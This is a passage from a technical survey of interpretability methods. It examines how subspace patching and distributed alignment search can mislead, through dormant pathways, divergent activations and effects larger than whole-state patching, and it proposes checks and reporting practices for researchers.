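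The residual-stream direction needed a different test, because every direction at that point can be read by at least one later component. Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the direction lies in the 192 of 768 dimensions read by the three main heads that use the name-order signal. This "readable part" in the table made up 91% of the direction's length, compared with about half for a random vector.

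They had two further reasons to trust this direction, neither of which relies on the patching score that DAS optimised. First, they computed which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the three heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random vectors. Second, they measured what each earlier component writes along the learned direction. Only the heads in layers 7 and 8 that were already known to send the signal wrote something that depended on the name order. The direction therefore links the heads known to write this signal to the heads that read from it.

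### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect nearly every MLP between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it to contain a direction of this kind. The MLP's output matrix can produce any direction in the residual stream, so some pattern of hidden values would reproduce the signal if it occurred. The hidden layer also takes its input from the residual stream, so its values vary with the signal, including in the 2,304 or more dimensions that the output matrix maps to zero. DAS only has to combine that pattern with a direction in these dimensions that varies with the signal.

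Neither ingredient depends on what the MLP has learned. They confirmed this by replacing its weights with random ones of matching scale, training a direction in the random hidden layer, and adding the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference more than the direction in the trained MLP did. Random weights can't have learned to represent the order of two names, so finding a direction that works in the trained MLP is weak evidence that the trained MLP represents that order.

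The same reasoning applies to the editing of facts. ROME is a method that makes a model state a different fact, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, by adding a matrix of rank one to an MLP's output matrix *W*:

$$W' = W + ab^\top.$$

A patch along *v* changes the MLP's output by $(v^\top\Delta)\,Wv$. If we set *a* to this vector and choose *b* so that $b^\top h_b = 1$, the edit makes exactly the same change at that token. Makelov and colleagues also did the reverse, approximating ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions on one direction. The match was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the ignored part of each direction, the interventions stopped working, and every score was below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new fact.

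Dormant pathways could explain an earlier finding that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Using such a pathway is fine for an editing method, which is meant to change the model, but it means that a successful edit doesn't show where the original fact was stored.

### The reply: does the test fail a genuine direction?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They regard the directions as facts about how networks distribute information. They mainly object that the splitting test would also reject the third hidden value in the linear network, even though both sides call that value genuine.

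Vectors perpendicular to the output weights (0, 2, 1) do not affect the output. These include (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 2), the second of which overlaps with the third axis, (0, 0, 1). That axis therefore splits into a part that does not affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch from 5 into 1 using only the part that affects the output, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only a fifth of the effect remains, so by this test the genuine direction would count as an illusion.

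However, the 1.8 arises because the readable part has a length of 0.45, and the patching formula requires a unit vector. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the parts to unit length, and they claim that this would make the loss even larger. It actually removes the loss: the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The same calculation for the mixed direction gives:

| Direction | Output with the readable part as it is | Output with the readable part at unit length |
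|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), called genuine | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, called illusory | 2.6 | 5 |

At unit length both directions pass the test, and without rescaling the genuine one does worse. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the genuine direction here, but not because it rejects that direction. A linear network with one output has only one readable direction, and patching along it always reproduces the source's output. GPT-2 small's MLP has 768 readable dimensions, so the readable part of a learned direction can lose its effect even at unit length, as in the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%.

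Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that the labels in the linear network depend on the choice of axes. We can rotate the hidden layer so that its axes are

$$\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \frac{(-1,1,-2)}{\sqrt6}, \qquad \frac{(-1,1,1)}{\sqrt3}.$$

The hidden state is then (0.71*x*, −1.22*x*, 0) and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The first coordinate now carries *x* to the output, the second is disconnected and the third is dormant. The supposedly illusory direction is therefore now the genuine one, and the old third axis is a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. The network's behaviour does not favour either description.

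In GPT-2 small, a rotation that made the MLP direction look genuine would have to mix the MLP's hidden values with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues object to such mixing because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work. They therefore assume that a model's components are meaningful units. This assumption is reasonable, and most research on how transformers work relies on it, but the linear network doesn't support it.

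### Must a representation avoid ignored directions?

Wu and colleagues also argue that there is no reason to expect real representations to exclude directions that later layers ignore. In the linear network, inputs move the state along (1, 0, 1), and half of the squared length of that vector lies along the first axis, which has no effect on the output. A learned direction that follows the natural variation of the activations will usually include a component that later layers ignore.

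This is correct, so a direction should be judged by how much of its effect depends on the part the model does not use, not by whether it has such a part. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small also extends outside the 192 dimensions that the three heads read, but removing that part lowered the direction's effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Wu and colleagues are also wary of the evidence that the ignored part separates the two name orders better than the readable part, since activations can correlate with a variable without affecting the output. But Makelov and colleagues use it to show that the readable part barely varies, which is a claim about the activations. They rely on patching for their claim about effects on the output.

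### Is 4.2% a failed search?

By the usual standard of DAS, the search in the MLP found nothing. GPT-2 small names the right person in 91.6% of the sentences, but patching the learned direction produced the predicted answer in only 4.2%. Wu and colleagues compare this with scores of about 85% in the Alpaca experiments. In their replication, one direction reached 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues similarly think that the MLP plays no real part in the task.

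The two groups disagree about whether the direction would have misled anyone. Wu and colleagues note that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when nothing important has changed. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. In that example, though, the model had almost no preference to begin with. In the experiment, lowering the average logit difference by 46.7% reduces the odds in favor of the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several heads share the signal and three such effects together would change the answer.

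Each argument holds for some users of the method. Someone who reports interchange intervention accuracy would have discarded the direction, while someone who reports only the logit difference might have concluded that the MLP carries the name order. Reporting both measures makes this mistake less likely, but high accuracy doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, as the linear network shows.

In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in an MLP's hidden layer that, when patched, could make the model give one landmark the location of another. Patching the whole hidden layer had a negligible effect. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may not work on any other pair and tests only the uninteresting causal model "return the source's answer". Because of these objections, the result can't support conclusions about where the model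 stores facts. But the objections don't account for the result. The obvious direction for a single pair is the difference between its two states, and patching along it has the same negligible effect as patching the whole hidden layer, so DAS must have found a different direction.

### Dormant, or cancelling?

A second description of the linear network leads to a different conclusion. Let *a* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 and *b* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/√2 be the coordinates along the mixed direction and the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane. The output is then

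$$\sqrt2\,a - \sqrt2\,b + h_3.$$

On every real input, *a* and *b* are equal and their contributions cancel. Wu and colleagues therefore see the network as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies the input in two ways. A patch along the mixed direction changes *a* but not *b*, so their contributions no longer cancel.

In this view, the MLP in GPT-2 small would contain two subspaces that both carry the name order and normally offset each other. Makelov and colleagues can't exclude this, but they find it implausible because the two contributions would have to cancel almost exactly, probably in every MLP along the path. Components of language models often oppose each other, as the work on self-repair shows, but usually only partially. The experiment with random weights is a better reason for doubt, because it produced the same kind of direction where no learned cancellation could exist.

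Huang and Hahn use this relation between *a* and *b* to defend their own patching experiments. Knowing *a* reveals *b* exactly, so a method that looks for independent subspaces wouldn't separate the two. Huang and Hahn also patch only in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

The two sides later came closer to agreeing. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of their paper that Makelov and colleagues published at ICLR 2024. That version's abstract still refers to illusions but attributes them to ["naïve approaches"](Makelov and colleagues) to subspace interventions.

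### Interventions that create unnatural states

The state (3, 2, 1) never occurs in the linear network on real inputs, because the second value is always 0. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study such states more generally in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, and call a state divergent if it lies outside the range the network produces for the class in question.

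Divergence from natural activations is hard to avoid. If a class's activations fill a disc of radius *r*, patching one coordinate between the points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) can give (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that patching can't leave in this way are boxes aligned with the patched axes. They also compared natural and altered states for three methods: adding a difference of means, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. In all three, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

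Some divergence is harmless, such as a change along a disconnected direction. In a nonlinear network, some changes along connected directions can also leave the output unchanged. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, and the coordinate is usually 1 when another variable is low and 3 when that variable is high. Patching a 1 into a state where the other variable is high creates a combination that does not normally occur, but the output stays the same because the sign is still positive.

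Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units' outputs is positive. Natural class-A states activate the first or second unit, and natural class-B states activate none. Adding the difference between the class averages to one class-B state changes its class to A, but only by activating the third unit, which no natural state activates. A researcher who checked only the output would take this as confirmation that the difference of means carries the class.

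To confirm that the unnatural state was responsible, Grant and colleagues moved it to the nearest point among mixtures of natural class-A states, and the network no longer chose class A. This check is weaker than it appears, because the nearest point is the midpoint between two class-A states, and the network doesn't assign that midpoint to class A. The same move would have removed the effect of any patch that produced a nearby state, whichever unit the patch activated.

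A hidden pathway can also affect the output in some contexts but not others. In an extended version of the network, the patched state gives class A until a separate context value exceeds 0.75, and then gives a third class, C. In unpatched runs, a context value below 1 can't produce class C. So a patch may look successful on the test inputs but have an unexpected effect in other contexts. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states diverge and trying the patch in varied contexts.

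### Training patches to stay near natural states

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss. For each patch, they take natural inputs on which all the variables have the values that the patched state should represent, and average their states to get a target $h_{CL}$. The added term for the patched state $\hat h$ is

$$L_{CL} = \tfrac12 \lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{CL}),$$

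which is smaller when the two states are close and point the same way. In the Boundless DAS experiment from *Interpretability at Scale*, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

They also tried a version that applies the term only within the learned subspaces, using artificial activations with two known variables and 16 dimensions of noise. Compared with ordinary DAS, it reduced the distance between patched and natural states along the two variables from 0.032 to 0.007. Both methods were almost perfectly accurate, but the new version did better when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the other group, so it may be a useful warning sign.

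The remedy requires natural inputs with the right combination of values, and Grant and colleagues had to generate these specially for the language-model experiment. They acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless.

Distance is a poor guide in the linear network. The natural state for *x* = 5 is (5, 0, 5). The patch along the mixed direction ends 4.9 away from that state, and the patch of the third hidden value ends 4 away, although both give the right output. Checking the size of the patch doesn't help either. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a patch never moves the state further than the full difference between source and base, so it can activate a dormant pathway while the size of the activations looks normal.

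### Tests to run

A researcher who has learned a direction *v* inside an MLP can check for a dormant pathway as follows:

1. **Split the direction.** Let *W* be the MLP's output matrix and $W^+$ its pseudoinverse. The readable part is $r = W^+Wv$ and the ignored part is $n = v - r$. Rescale *r* to unit length, patch along it, and compare the effect with that of *v*. For a subspace, split every basis vector and patch the space that all the parts span.
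2. **Measure how much each part varies.** The difference that the patch transfers is $v^\top\Delta = n^\top\Delta + r^\top\Delta$, so $n^\top\Delta / v^\top\Delta$ is the share that comes from the ignored part. If the output in GPT-2 small responded in proportion to the patch, the published effects and lengths would put this share at about 84%. A high share is a warning and not a proof, since it is 80% for the third hidden value in the linear network.
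3. **Patch the whole component on the same pairs.** If this has little effect but patching *v* has a large one, as with −8% and 46.7%, the patch probably works by separating values that normally change together. The comparison is less useful when the real pathway runs through the same component. In the linear network, for example, patching the whole state has the same effect as patching the mixed direction.
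4. **Repeat the search with random MLP weights.** If it succeeds about as well, the direction says little about what the MLP has learned.

In the residual stream, the split requires knowing which later components read the variable, because every part of the state may affect at least one later component. One can then check whether the components that read the variable respond to the learned direction, and whether the components that write to that direction also do so on ordinary inputs without a patch.

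## Subspaces with a larger effect than the whole activation

In published results, patching a subspace often changes the output more than patching the whole activation that contains it. In GPT-2 small, patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues learned lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole state lowered it by 123.6%. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, report a direction that scores 109.8% at a site where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks, and the typical score of DAS was two to three times that of whole-state patching.

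Patching a learned subspace can have a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same site. In a recent preprint, Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that most of this excess comes from the training objective rather than from the subspace isolating the variable more cleanly. Their proofs are machine-checked, but the measurements come only from their group.

### How a part can exceed the whole

As before, let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$, so that patching along a unit vector *v* adds $(v^\top\Delta)\,v$ to the base state. Let *w* be the gradient of the logit difference at the site, which gives the response of the output to a small change along each coordinate. If the output responds linearly, the effect is

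$$e(v) = (w^\top v)(v^\top \Delta).$$

Whole-state patching adds all of Δ and has the effect $w^\top\Delta$. Now take perpendicular unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ that span the space. The pieces $(v_i^\top\Delta)\,v_i$ add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the whole effect:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(v_i) = w^\top \Delta.$$

The effect of one part can therefore exceed the effect of the whole only if the effects of the other parts add up to a negative number. In a real network this holds to first order, ignoring terms that grow with the square of the change or faster.

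For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1). The source differs from the base only in the first coordinate, but the output depends on both.

| Patch | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.207 |
| Along (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.207 |

The direction in the third row has the largest possible effect. It lies halfway between Δ and *w*, so patching along it turns some of the difference in the first coordinate into a change of 0.35 in the second, which switching the input never changes. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves the second coordinate back by 0.35, so its effect is negative even though nothing in this network opposes the variable. The direction with the largest effect doesn't isolate the variable, which lies along (1, 0).

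For a single pair whose whole-state effect is positive, the largest effect of one direction depends only on the angle *θ* between Δ and *w*. As a multiple of the whole-state effect, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

| Angle between Δ and *w* | Largest effect of one direction |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 45° | 1.21 |
| 60° | 1.50 |
| 80° | 3.38 |
| 85° | 6.24 |

When the two directions are at 90°, the whole state has no effect, but a direction halfway between them still does. With *w* = (0, 1) in the example, its effect is 0.5. This halfway direction is the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues described.

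### Many pairs and more dimensions

A learned subspace has to work on many pairs at once. The average effect of a direction over the pairs is $v^\top M v$, where

$$M = \text{average of } \tfrac12\big(w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\big).$$

The largest average effect of one direction is the largest eigenvalue of *M*. For a subspace of rank *k*, it is the sum of the *k* largest eigenvalues. Patching the whole state gives the sum of all the eigenvalues, including the negative ones.

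If a task has only two possible answers, the logit difference at the last state before the output depends on almost the same direction for every pair. *M* then has one positive eigenvalue and one negative eigenvalue, and the rest are zero. One dimension is enough to reach the maximum effect, and further dimensions add nothing. They need not lower the effect to that of the whole activation either, because a subspace of any size smaller than the whole space can leave out the negative direction.

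With more answers, a one-dimensional subspace may not show an excess. Suppose that two kinds of pair are equally common and use separate planes of a four-dimensional state, each with the Δ and *w* of the example. The eigenvalues of *M* are then 0.604, 0.604, −0.104 and −0.104, so the largest effects for ranks 1 to 4 are 0.604, 1.207, 1.104 and 1. The effect is larger than the whole state's only at ranks 2 and 3.

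Tanyel and Ayvaz tested ranks 2, 4, 16 and 64 at the last state, using DAS with cross-entropy. Among the combinations of task and model in which some subspace could reliably exceed the total effect, DAS did so in about 98% at every rank. In tasks with two answers, the largest effect they found hardly grew with the rank. Their twenty-name version of the Mary and John task behaved like the four-dimensional example. At rank 1, DAS reached a median of only 0.15 to 0.23 times the total effect, depending on the model. It reached 1.13 to 1.60 times the total effect at rank 16 and was still above it at rank 64.

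If a search takes the smallest subspace that reproduces 90% of the whole-state effect, a direction with an excess passes at rank 1, even if much of its effect is absent when the whole state is patched. At the last state, a two-answer task passes at rank 1 whatever the variable is, because patching along *w*, scaled to unit length, gives $w^\top\Delta$, the same as patching the whole state. In 798 combinations of task and model, the median effect of patching along *w* was 1.000 times the total effect. A rank of 1 at that site reflects the number of answers and gives no information about how the model stored the variable earlier.

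### The effect of the training loss at the last state

The main experiment covers 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks include those from CausalGym, movie reviews, facts about cities and people, and more grammatical constructions from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. After exclusions, 1,168 combinations of task and model remained. The last state is a complete cut, so patching the whole state there gives exactly the total effect.

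Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions with each loss from the same random starts. The cross-entropy directions had a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. The directions trained with squared error, using the total effect as the target, missed it by a median of 3%. In a typical case, where Llama-3.2-3B names the language of a city, the cross-entropy direction had a larger effect than the whole activation on all 100 test pairs.

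Before any training, the angle formula predicts how large the excess can be. In the two-answer tasks, the median angle between the average change of the state and the direction that the output depends on was 79.7°, which gives a maximum effect of 3.3 times that of the whole activation. The angle measured on the training pairs predicted the largest effect on the test pairs with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model. Gemma-2-9B is an exception because it limits its logits with a curved function, which makes the linear approximation worse. Training with cross-entropy reached a median of 76 to 97% of the largest effect across models.

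One less convincing explanation is that a second feature changes together with the variable and counteracts its effect on the answer, which would make the whole-state effect too small. The change of noun in CausalGym's number-agreement pairs could be such a feature, but the median effects were about the same on the rebuilt pairs that change only the number (1.20 to 2.14 times the total effect, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs).

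The excess persisted on new sentence templates for the task with two names in all 13 models tested, which suggests that the directions had not just overfitted to their training pairs. Larger changes to the test sentences often removed it, however. On a test set with different constructions, some direction still reliably exceeded the total effect in only 97 of 210 cases, and the median effect of DAS fell to 0.45 times the total effect.

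The excess also grows with model size. Within the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the cross-entropy effect, measured as a multiple of the total effect, rose by a median of 16 to 29% from the smallest to the largest of three sizes. The largest effect available to any direction grew faster, by 24 to 41%. A higher DAS score in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the variable more neatly.

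### Inside the network

At a single word in an earlier layer, a subspace's effect is compared with the effect of patching the whole state at that site. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this whole-state effect in six models with up to a billion parameters, at every part of the sentence and every second layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a reliably larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input reaches. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 times the total effect.

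At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no reliable positive effect, even when a second position was patched too. Most of these DAS effects were small. The median was 0.04 times the total effect, and nine in ten were below 0.43. A map of DAS scores would still mark these sites as part of the mechanism.

Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with all later attention weights fixed at their values from the base run. This removed 58% of the excess, summed over all sites, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. At the 4,300 sites, fixing the weights removed 75% of the effect of DAS.

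A learned direction can raise attention to a word just as it raises the output in the two-dimensional example. An attention head gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights. To raise a position's weight from 1% to 50%, its score must rise by 4.6. If the difference between the two inputs' activations is perpendicular to the direction that affects this score, whole-state patching leaves the score unchanged to first order. Patching along a direction halfway between that difference and the direction that affects the score does change it, so the last position can start attending to a word that it ignores in both ordinary runs.

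This also explains the imbalance between mirrored pairs in the movie reviews. When the source review was negative, patching the learned direction at the verb raised the last word's attention to the verb and shifted the answer a lot. When the source was positive, patching the same direction lowered that attention, and the answer barely shifted.

The theory is less accurate here than at the last state. The predicted and measured excesses had an average rank correlation of 0.62. At 4,894 sites, a trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The comparison with whole-state patching uses only the two measured effects, so it doesn't depend on the theory.

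### Removing the excess

A squared-error loss that targets the total effect isn't suitable inside the network, since one site usually produces only part of that effect. With this loss, the learned subspace's effect exceeded that of patching the whole state by a median of 0.09 times the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead targeted the effect of patching the whole state at that site, the learned subspace's effect stayed close to the target.

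The result is partly built in, because the loss rewards this outcome, but it does show that patching a subspace need not produce the excess. Better evidence comes from directions found without training on interventions. The difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole state, summed over sites, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. The excess thus depends on which direction one patches, and losses that reward a larger effect, such as cross-entropy, tend to select directions that produce it.

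Restricting the search should help too. In a 2,048-dimensional state with an angle of 80°, an unrestricted direction can reach 3.38 times the whole-state effect. If the search covers only the average change of the state and seven random directions, the expected maximum is about 1.03 times the whole-state effect. This calculation assumes that all pairs share one direction of change or one output direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz don't test the restricted search as a training method.

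### What CausalGym's ranking measures

CausalGym gives each method one direction per site and measures how far patching it moves the log odds from the base's answer towards the source's. For each layer it takes the method's best region of the sentence, and then it averages over layers. In Pythia-1b, the results were:

| Method | Score | Selectivity | Median share of whole-state score |
|---|---|---|---|
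| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 2.38 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 0.95 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 0.78 |
| Two clusters (k-means) | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.48 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 | 0.46 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Selectivity is a method's score on the main task minus its score on a control task, where arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give" replace the correct answers. A method scores well on the control task if it can make the model produce any answer, even an arbitrary one. DAS is less selective than the probe, and Arora and colleagues suggested that much of its lead in raw score comes from having access to the model's outputs during training.

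The last column, from Tanyel and Ayvaz, changes how to read the ranking. A method that transferred exactly what the whole state transfers would score 1. The probe comes close, while DAS is well above 1. The other methods fall short partly because of the swapped token positions in the released code. In the five smallest Pythia models, correcting the positions raised the probe to at least 0.96 on the affected tasks, about as high as the difference of means. The principal component and k-means still scored only 0.12 to 0.36, so their low ranks mostly reflect the methods themselves. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 after retraining.

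Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models to check whether DAS's lead over whole-state patching came from finding better sites, which would have justified it. Whole-state patching had about as large an effect at DAS's best sites as at its own, so almost all of the lead was excess over whole-state patching at the same sites.

The maps are still useful for following a variable through the sentence. Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace how Pythia-1b passes on the negation in "No farmer that…", and the route they described agrees with whole-state patching. But the DAS map is misleading at the first word. From layer 6 to layer 8, patching the learned direction there had 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, while patching the whole state had at most 0.06 times. Fixing the attention weights removed at least 97% of the DAS effect.

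### The sentiment direction above 100%

Tigges and colleagues looked for a direction that carries sentiment, using short movie reviews from a template. In Pythia-1.4b, patching their DAS direction restored 109.8% of the logit difference, compared with 73.9% for the difference of means and 71.1% for a probe. Two and three dimensions gave 110.4% and 110.2%, almost the same as one, as the theory predicts for two answers. But the extra dimensions made the subspace generalise worse to sentences from real reviews, where the score fell from 47.0% with one dimension to 42.8% with two and 35.9% with three.

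The published code measures the score by patching the direction at every position of a layer. This is a complete cut, so patching the whole state there must give 100%. But the code learns the direction by patching only the adjective. Since the loss was never applied at the site where the score was measured, we can't attribute the extra 9.8 points directly to the loss.

The excess over 100% may also be noise, since there were only 22 to 28 test prompts per model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code on Pythia-1.4b, they got 114.7%, with a 95% interval of 85.0% to 137.4% after accounting for the choice of the best layer. Of the seven models they tested, only Pythia-410m showed a large excess, at 198.8%, and its interval includes 100% once corrected for the small number of prompts.

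The evidence that the direction affects sentiment judgements doesn't depend on a score above 100%. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the separate possibility that one direction isn't enough, and examines whether the way a sentiment is used changes its representation beyond a shared direction.

### Why accuracy can hide the excess

Interchange intervention accuracy measures only whether the patched model gives the expected answer, so a patch that reproduces the source's logit difference scores the same as one that far exceeds it.

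The excess can increase the measured accuracy if the model makes mistakes. Suppose the logit difference is −3 on the base input and −0.5 on the source input. Patching the whole last state raises the difference by 2.5, to −0.5, and fails because the difference is still negative. A learned direction with three times that effect raises it to 4.5 and succeeds. The direction then seems more accurate than the unpatched model.

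Tanyel and Ayvaz found both patterns at the last state. The cross-entropy directions had reliably larger effects than the whole state in 1,103 cases. In 555 of these, the directions also had reliably higher accuracy, and in 317, both the directions and the whole state had 100% accuracy. Depending on the model, median accuracy was 96 to 100% for the cross-entropy directions, 93 to 97% for the whole state, and 86 to 94% for the squared-error directions aimed at the total effect. Ranking by accuracy would therefore favour the directions whose effects exceed the whole state's by more.

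This comparison works only when the source's own answer is the one the causal model predicts. Otherwise, as in the carry example with 2048 + 3007, higher accuracy than whole-state patching isn't a sign of excess.

### A reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside whole-state patching, in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with its uncertainty. Also measure what the site adds when it is patched together with one other position in the same layer, and use whichever of the two values was larger on the training pairs. At a complete cut, the total effect already gives the answer.
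2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the loss selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference isn't reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

In every case, they also repeat the learned patch with the later attention weights fixed.

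One row of their results concerns the verb "cherished" at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, in a movie review. All effects are multiples of the total effect:

| Quantity | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state reference | 0.102 | 0.093 to 0.110 |
| Learned effect | 0.86 | |
| Ratio | 8.5 | 7.8 to 9.3 |
| Learned effect with attention fixed | 0.09 | |

The reference is reliably above zero, so the model passes some sentiment information through this site, but this accounts for only about a tenth of the total effect. Judging by the learned effect alone, the share would be 86%. The excess is about 76 percentage points, and nearly all of it passes through attention, because fixing the attention weights removes 89% of the learned effect.

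The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair, plus the runs needed to choose the second position, and works for a direction found by any method. Its reference can be too low because it patches only the last token of each region and combines at most two regions, so it leaves out any effect that requires patching three regions together. A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a direction, since the reference may include a second position that the learned patch doesn't change.

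The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the variable lies along the direction being patched. In the first example, where Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1), patching along *w* gives exactly the whole-state effect of 1, although the variable lies along (1, 0). The mixed direction in Makelov and colleagues' linear network also passes. Their residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small shows an excess despite independent evidence that the model uses it.

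## Checking that the subspace carries the variable it is named after

A model can use a subspace for something other than the variable a researcher names it after. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) reports a case in arithmetic verification, where a model judges whether a calculation is correct. The study ran DAS on three instruction-tuned language models and found a subspace that seemed to encode whether a calculation was correct. Intervening on it could correct the models' wrong answers.

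On held-out samples, a probe trained to recover the true answer did no better than chance, while a probe trained to recover the model's own answer was right every time. The subspace carried the answer the model was going to give, whether or not it was true.

### Why correcting wrong answers proves little

When a task has only two answers, any change that flips a wrong answer makes it right. Suppose a model wrongly labels 17 + 25 = 42 as false. If we patch in the subspace's value from a true calculation that the model labels correctly, the model then labels 17 + 25 = 42 as true. This would happen whether the subspace carried the truth of the calculation or only the model's answer.

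We can test whether the subspace carries the truth of a calculation or the model's answer by patching from a run where the model is wrong. Suppose the model accepts the false calculation 17 + 26 = 42, and we patch the subspace from this run into a run on another false calculation, which the model rejects. If the subspace carries the truth, its value is the same in both runs, so the patch should not change the answer. If it carries the model's answer, the patch should make the model accept the second calculation.

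Probes also need inputs on which the model's answer differs from the truth. A probe that perfectly reads the model's answer agrees with the truth exactly as often as the model does. If the model judges calculations with 90% accuracy, the probe would score 90% for truth, and the subspace would appear to carry truth when it carries the model's answer. Such a probe could score at chance for truth only because the model's answers on the held-out samples did not predict the truth.

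The result covers one task in three models. DAS learns from changes in the answer, so it would naturally find a subspace that carries the answer, and the truth could still be elsewhere in the activations. In the same study, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps before it answers, corrected the models' mistakes. The study reports that it did so by bypassing the subspace.

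The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on arithmetic puzzles that require searching and backtracking. They used probes, differences of means and direct optimisation to look for a direction that represents whether the reasoning is on the right track. They found statistically significant directions, but none consistently improved the model's reasoning when they intervened on it. The label "correctness" may therefore describe only what can be read from such a direction, not its effect on the model.

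### Random subspaces

Random subspaces of the same rank are the most common control, but the comparison is not entirely fair because patching a random subspace usually changes the state less than patching a learned one. Patching a random 73-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional state moves the state only about 13% as far as patching the whole state. The random patch may therefore fail because it changes the state too little, rather than because it changes the wrong directions.

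In their study of relations in Llama-3-8B, Tang and colleagues added random noise of the same length inside their 73-dimensional subspace, outside it, or in all directions. The model tolerated considerable noise outside the subspace, but its performance fell quickly when the noise was inside. This shows that the output is more sensitive to these directions than to others. Some of that sensitivity was expected, because they had chosen directions that vary with the output vector of the correct answer. Adding noise also can't show which variable the directions carry.

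*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) looks for a subspace that represents whether a statement is correct. It compares steering along the correctness direction with steering along a random direction, and along the same random direction after removing its overlap with the correctness direction. These two controls are almost the same in a state with thousands of dimensions. The typical cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions, so there is hardly any overlap to remove.

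A stricter baseline is an intervention that could succeed without using the proposed mechanism. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) calls this baseline's success rate leakage and counts only the learned subspace's improvement over it. If the baseline succeeds on 40% of pairs and the subspace on 70%, the subspace contributes 30 percentage points. But the "truth" subspace in the arithmetic study could also pass this test, since a subspace that carries the model's answer has a large effect on the answer.

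### Arbitrary labels and untrained networks

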